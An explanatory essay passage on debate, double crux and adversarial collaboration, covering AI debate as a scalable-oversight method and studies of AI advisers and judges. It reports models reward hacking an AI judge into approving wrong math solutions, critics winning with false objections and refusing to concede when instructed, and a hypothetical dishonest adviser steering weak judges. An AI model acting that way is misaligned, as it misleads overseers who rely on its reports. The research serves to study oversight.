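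This may be due more to the questions than to debate itself, since one quotation or one failed test can often settle them. After one round of the water-meter dispute, by contrast, the judge would know almost nothing. Most of the AI debaters also weren't trained to use the later rounds well. The skilled human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment may have used them better, since in a quarter of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the judge had stopped after a single round.

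### Do persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They made debaters of different strengths from four AI models, ranked them in a tournament by how often they convinced the judge, and had each debate a copy of itself. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if persuasive skill only made falsehoods sound better. More persuasive consultants, however, led to less accurate judges.

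This is probably because skilled debaters find better evidence, and the correct answer has more good evidence to find. A skilled consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave that evidence out. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared GPT-4 with people, who were more skilled debaters. Judges were more accurate with people than with GPT-4 in debates (84 versus 78 percent) and less accurate in consultancies (74 versus 80 percent), but neither difference was statistically significant.

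Later evidence is weaker. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study found a smaller improvement in judges' accuracy on tasks with an article the judge couldn't see, and no clear trend on tasks without one. Debaters seemed more persuasive when they chose the most persuasive of four drafts, but judges didn't become clearly more accurate. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments hardly rewarded accuracy, though they heard from only one side.

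Khan and colleagues also measured accuracy with two copies of the same debater, so the two sides were always equally skilled. Their rating system, which comes from chess, shows why this matters. A debater's chance of winning is:

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))*

Suppose that having the right answer is worth 200 rating points. If Ana and Ben are equally skilled, whoever is right wins 76 percent of the time. If the one who is wrong is 200 points more skilled, each wins half the time, and if the gap is 400 points, the one who is right wins only 24 percent of the time. Improving both debaters may help the judge, but improving only one of them can make the verdicts less accurate than a coin toss. In public debates, nobody makes sure that the speakers are equally skilled.

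### Systems that train to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, so the most relevant experiments are those in which the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues had a small language model debate copies of itself about the stories hidden from the judge, and rewarded speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. They didn't tell the model which side was right. As the model got better at winning, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When they instead trained consultants to win, they found no such improvement.

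This modest gain came in the setting most favorable to debate, with hidden text and confirmed quotes. The researchers had also retrained the judge. Before that, it agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a more realistic kind of training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge scores a model's answers and the model learns to get higher scores. The danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to raise its scores without doing the task any better. The researchers used mathematics problems so they could compare the judge's scores with the correct answers, which they did not use in training.

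Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get the judge to approve wrong solutions. The judge's scores went up, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the model trained on the correct answers. The gain of about 2 points from using a critic is small, but accuracy also didn't fall afterward, which matters more because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

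Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. This made the judge easier to fool, but letting the proposer reply to the critic partly offset the effect. This is some evidence that replies help after all, at least when the judge can't solve the problem alone and the debaters have practiced using them.

But debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In early trials, the critic's objections grew longer, and it won nearly every debate because length swayed the judge too easily. A limit of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Spreading (speaking very fast) in school debates led to a similar compromise in public forum.

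Even with the limits, the critics didn't become honest advisers. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did, even when instructed to. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded critics for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, whichever it was. Other training showed that the critics could learn to recognize the right verdict themselves, but they improved only slowly at getting this judge to accept it.

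In another 2026 experiment with mathematics problems, Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with false objections. Both teams could see what the critics were doing because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, they could not have told from a rising win rate whether the debaters were getting better at mathematics or at fooling the judge.

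## Letting the disputants settle the question themselves

The critics in the training experiments learned to win with false objections because their reward depended on a judge's verdict. Some procedures for handling a disagreement have no winner. The disputants try to agree with each other or, if they can't, to agree on a test.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organization that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. A crux is a disputed point that would change a disputant's mind on the main question if they turned out to be wrong about it. A double crux is a point that is a crux for both disputants. Suppose Ana thinks the town should replace its dam and Ben thinks it shouldn't.

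1. They make the disagreement specific. "Replace" could mean this year or someday, so they settle on whether the council should vote for a new dam this spring.
2. Each goes through his or her own reasons, asking, "If this were false, would I change my mind?" Ana has said that a new dam would save money, but she would want one even if it didn't, because she thinks the old dam leaks. Ben has talked about trucks and herons, but he would still be opposed if there were no herons. His real reason is that he thinks the old dam is sound.
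3. They compare their answers. Both positions depend on whether the dam leaks, so this is a double crux.
4. They check that they mean it. Ben imagines engineers finding a leak and asks himself whether he would really vote for a new dam. He realizes that a trickle wouldn't persuade him, so they agree on a threshold of 5 liters a second.
5. They look for a way to measure the leak. If they can't find one, they repeat the process, asking what would change their minds about whether the dam leaks.

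When Ben was debating for a trophy, the herons won him the round. Here he has to admit that they don't matter to him.

The method also works if beliefs are probabilities. Suppose Ana is 80 percent confident that the town needs a new dam and Ben is 20 percent confident. Finding a leak would raise them to 90 and 70, and finding the dam sound would lower them to 30 and 10. Either result would shrink the gap between them from 60 points to 20. A person's confidence now should equal the average of what he or she expects it to be after the test, so Ana must think there is a five-in-six chance of finding a leak, and Ben a one-in-six chance. A good double crux is therefore usually something the two people would bet on differently.

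The evidence for double crux is thin. Sabien calls his own account preliminary in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook. Dan, a CFAR staff member, gives examples of disagreements that should suit it, such as two founders who disagree about their startup's focus. Such people already want the same thing and accept the same kinds of evidence. By contrast, the creationist Ken Ham ruled out changing his mind, so he has no crux to offer. A commenter on the essay *Double Crux* suspected that the crux itself might not help much, and that people may benefit mainly from having something to work on other than winning. An experiment could test this by asking some pairs to look for cruxes and others just to talk without trying to win.

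### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Scientists who disagree can go further and run the test together. In an adversarial collaboration, they jointly design a study and say in advance which results would count against each of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to popularize the method, although his first attempt went badly. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he describes disagreeing with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his view and he lost, he did the same.

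Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point" benefit, because people become so much cleverer when they see a result they don't like. Before the experiment, they struggle to think of a small change to their theory that would explain the unwelcome result, so they provisionally accept the test. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it to find such a change. Ben might sincerely agree that dye in the stream would prove him wrong, then see the dye and remember that water sometimes goes over the spillway, and he might be right.

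Kahneman's later rules allowed for this. He and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about whether putting a question in terms of frequencies stops people from making a certain mistake about probability. They chose an arbiter they both trusted, Barbara Mellers, who was responsible for the records. Both sides accepted in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and each could propose another experiment after seeing the results. In an interview with Big Think, Kahneman said that collaborators can write up the results in two voices and must be willing to accept a draw.

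All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations had messy results, and in each, both sides made wrong predictions. One was about whether people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Kahneman had argued that old people's regrets about things they never did are wistful rather than intense. The experiment showed that these regrets are mostly wistful but can be intense, which nobody had predicted. He came to think that such results are a good sign. Scientists working alone tend to choose experiments likely to support them, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for experiments likely to embarrass them.

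Kahneman's favorite collaboration was with Gary Klein, who admired experts' intuitions as much as Kahneman distrusted them. After six or seven years, they agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Klein still admired experts and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing them fail, but someone deciding whether to trust an expert can use the conditions without sharing either attitude.

### How often the opponents change their minds

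Kahneman concluded that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters." Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations about their experience (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025). About 34 percent reported some change in belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory now seemed right under different conditions.

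None of the 29 scholars surveyed said that the results favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. This is suspicious, since a result that favors one side should look bad to the other. It may be partly because scholars who did well were more willing to answer the survey, or because those who expected to lose never started a project. Everyone in the sample had finished or nearly finished a project, which probably also makes the method look more pleasant than it is. Even so, 27 would do it again, and none thought the work was worse than their usual research.

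Opponents do sometimes converge. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report a 2026 project on why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. An AI system organized the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the faces and the viewers' communities, and the error did grow in that case. The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the AI may not have caused the convergence. The question was also unusually narrow, and one well-designed comparison could settle most of it.

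### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it widely. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. The theory's proponents think this network is mostly at the back of the brain.

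*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that proponents of both theories helped design. The proponents agreed on what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people, using scanners or, in some patients, implanted electrodes, and analyzed the data. During the recordings, participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

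| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Result | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | The front must hold it | The front held its category, but mostly not its orientation | The back holds most of it, and adding the front doesn't help | As predicted |
| What happens while the picture stays visible? | The front responds when it appears and again when it vanishes | The second response was generally missing | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Found with electrodes, at a small share of sites |
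| Which regions synchronize? | The front briefly synchronizes with specialized visual areas | Found only with a secondary measure | Regions at the back stay synchronized | Not found |

Each theory therefore failed at something its proponents had said was important, but neither group gave up its theory. Proponents of integrated information theory wrote that the results supported their overall claim, but accepted that the data didn't support the prediction about synchronization. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, proponents of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data, and the consortium that ran the study declined to name a winner. Kahneman had predicted that theorists in such projects would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. That may be too harsh a judgment of these theorists, because the experiment tested claims about brain regions, and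 Ferrante and colleagues had pointed out that a theorist could revise those claims and keep the theory's mathematical core.

Critics also attacked the test itself. Zimmer (2025), in the New York Times, describes an open letter signed by 124 experts, who called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Another psychologist objected that other theories could have made the same predictions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more positive, but said the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds."

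Researchers with no stake in either theory now have a good reason to doubt that the front of the brain marks the end of an experience in the way the workspace theory predicted. The missing second response is hard to blame on weak equipment, because the same regions responded strongly when the picture appeared. As with Goldman's eclipse, a prediction written down beforehand is useful to onlookers, even if neither theorist will concede. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another joint test, in monkeys and mice, that proponents of both theories have since helped plan.

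### Eight weeks on the risk from AI

Theories of consciousness make predictions about the next experiment, but in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a question about the rest of the century. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100, and 11 skeptics. The worried participants and two of the skeptics were specialists in the field. The other nine skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

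The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and talking online and by video. They also looked for cruxes, mostly whether particular events would happen by 2030.

| Group | Median hours | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that their small changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Moving from the skeptics' estimate to the concerned group's would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end.

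Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. In the dam example, one test closed two-thirds of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would bring them together, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow if nobody can answer the question yet, but people who could settle most of their dispute with an easy test have often already done so.

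The search for cruxes did show where the groups disagreed. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, including outcomes short of extinction, and the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast the world can change. The skeptics started from the fact that it usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

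Someone undecided could use these findings to ask which of those comparisons is better, instead of sitting through another general argument about AI. But the findings don't show which group is right. Whether their own peers would change their minds over time was also informative to the participants. Relying on peers is sensible if they have good judgment, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its mind because everyone is waiting for someone else to go first.

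### Two AI systems that can change their answers

AI systems have no careers to protect, so they might concede more easily. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a procedure that lets them concede. Two AI advisers first answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and says who has the better argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge chooses the final answer. In the debate version, each adviser must defend its first answer for all five turns.

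The exchange can end in three ways:

- **Agreement on the truth.** The adviser who was wrong adopts the right answer.
- **Agreement on an error.** The adviser who was right gives it up.
- **No agreement.** The judge has to choose between the two answers, as in a debate.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make 24 using the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 once each. One adviser multiplied 3 by 7 and added 3, leaving a 7 unused. The other had the correct solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7. On the first turn, each persuaded the other, so they swapped answers. On the second turn they swapped back. On the third, the adviser with the correct solution noticed the unused 7 and kept its answer, while the other switched to it. If the correct adviser had switched on the first turn and the other had not, they would have agreed on the wrong answer and stopped.

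The researchers used 620 questions from three sets of very hard problems. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam was written to test the limits of AI systems. They kept only questions on which one adviser started out right and the other wrong. The table shows average percentage accuracy with two weak judges.

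| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Advisers who can change their answers | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better adviser's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Letting the advisers change their answers worked better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. With debate, the judge did about as well as by tossing a coin between the two answers. But a user who knew which adviser was better could have ignored the discussion and done slightly better than 62.1 percent.

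The advisers agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. So the 62.1 percent mostly measures how often the advisers persuaded each other of the right answer rather than a wrong one. With GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judges did about 6 points better with this procedure than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

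When the researchers chose questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, the new procedure still usually beat debate. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, GPT-4o and Claude reached the right answer only about 35 percent of the time. On each question, one of them had started with the right answer, so picking an adviser at random would have worked better than discussion.

### The theorem about weak judges

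Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that this procedure beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The proof assumes that a judge with no ability picks between two competing answers at random. Such a judge is right half the time after a debate, because the debaters never agree. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

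1. Score each adviser by the square of the difference between its confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Call the average score *β*. Lower is better.
2. An adviser who holds a wrong answer with at least 50 percent confidence scores at least 0.25. So its answers are wrong at most *4β* of the time.
3. The chance that at least one of two such advisers is wrong is therefore at most *8β*, and they agree on the truth at least *1 − 8β* of the time.
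4. This is better than a coin toss if *β* is below 1/16, or about 0.06.

(The paper's formal definition uses confidence in the *correct* answer. On that definition an adviser could be confidently wrong and still score perfectly, so the proof needs the version above, which is also what the experiments measured.)

The theorem's result follows mostly from its assumption, since an adviser with a score that low is nearly always right by the end. The advisers in the experiments scored about 0.25 on average across all their moves, the same as if they had always claimed to be 50 percent sure. A crude conversion that counted "high" confidence as 75 percent explains part of this. Still, the theorem doesn't apply to advisers like these, so the case for the procedure rests on the experimental results.

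### When an adviser may be lying

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. They say that a dishonest adviser would be about equally dangerous in either procedure, but this seems to understate the danger in their own. Suppose an honest adviser has the right answer, and a dishonest one defends a wrong answer and never gives in. Suppose also that a judge who hears them debate picks the right answer 60 percent of the time. If the honest adviser may change its answer and does so in 30 percent of cases, the judge accepts the wrong answer in those cases and is right in 60 percent of the rest, or 42 percent of all cases. Letting the advisers agree can only lower the judge's accuracy here, because the dishonest one will never agree to the right answer.

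Irving and colleagues proposed debate with this situation in mind. Assigning the debaters opposing sides guarantees that one still has a reason to object when the other is persuasive. This helps only if the judge can use the objection, and the weak judges in these experiments mostly couldn't. People may do better, since Rahman and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after hearing AI debaters with fixed sides.

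The experiments also gave the advisers no reward for agreeing. If developers trained systems to reach agreement, the systems might learn to agree quickly on whatever was easiest to defend, and the judge would accept it. Even honest advisers won't correct a mistake they share from the start, because the procedure begins only when they disagree. A developer who doubts the advisers' honesty could let them look for agreement first, then reward a third system for finding a mistake in the answer they agree on.
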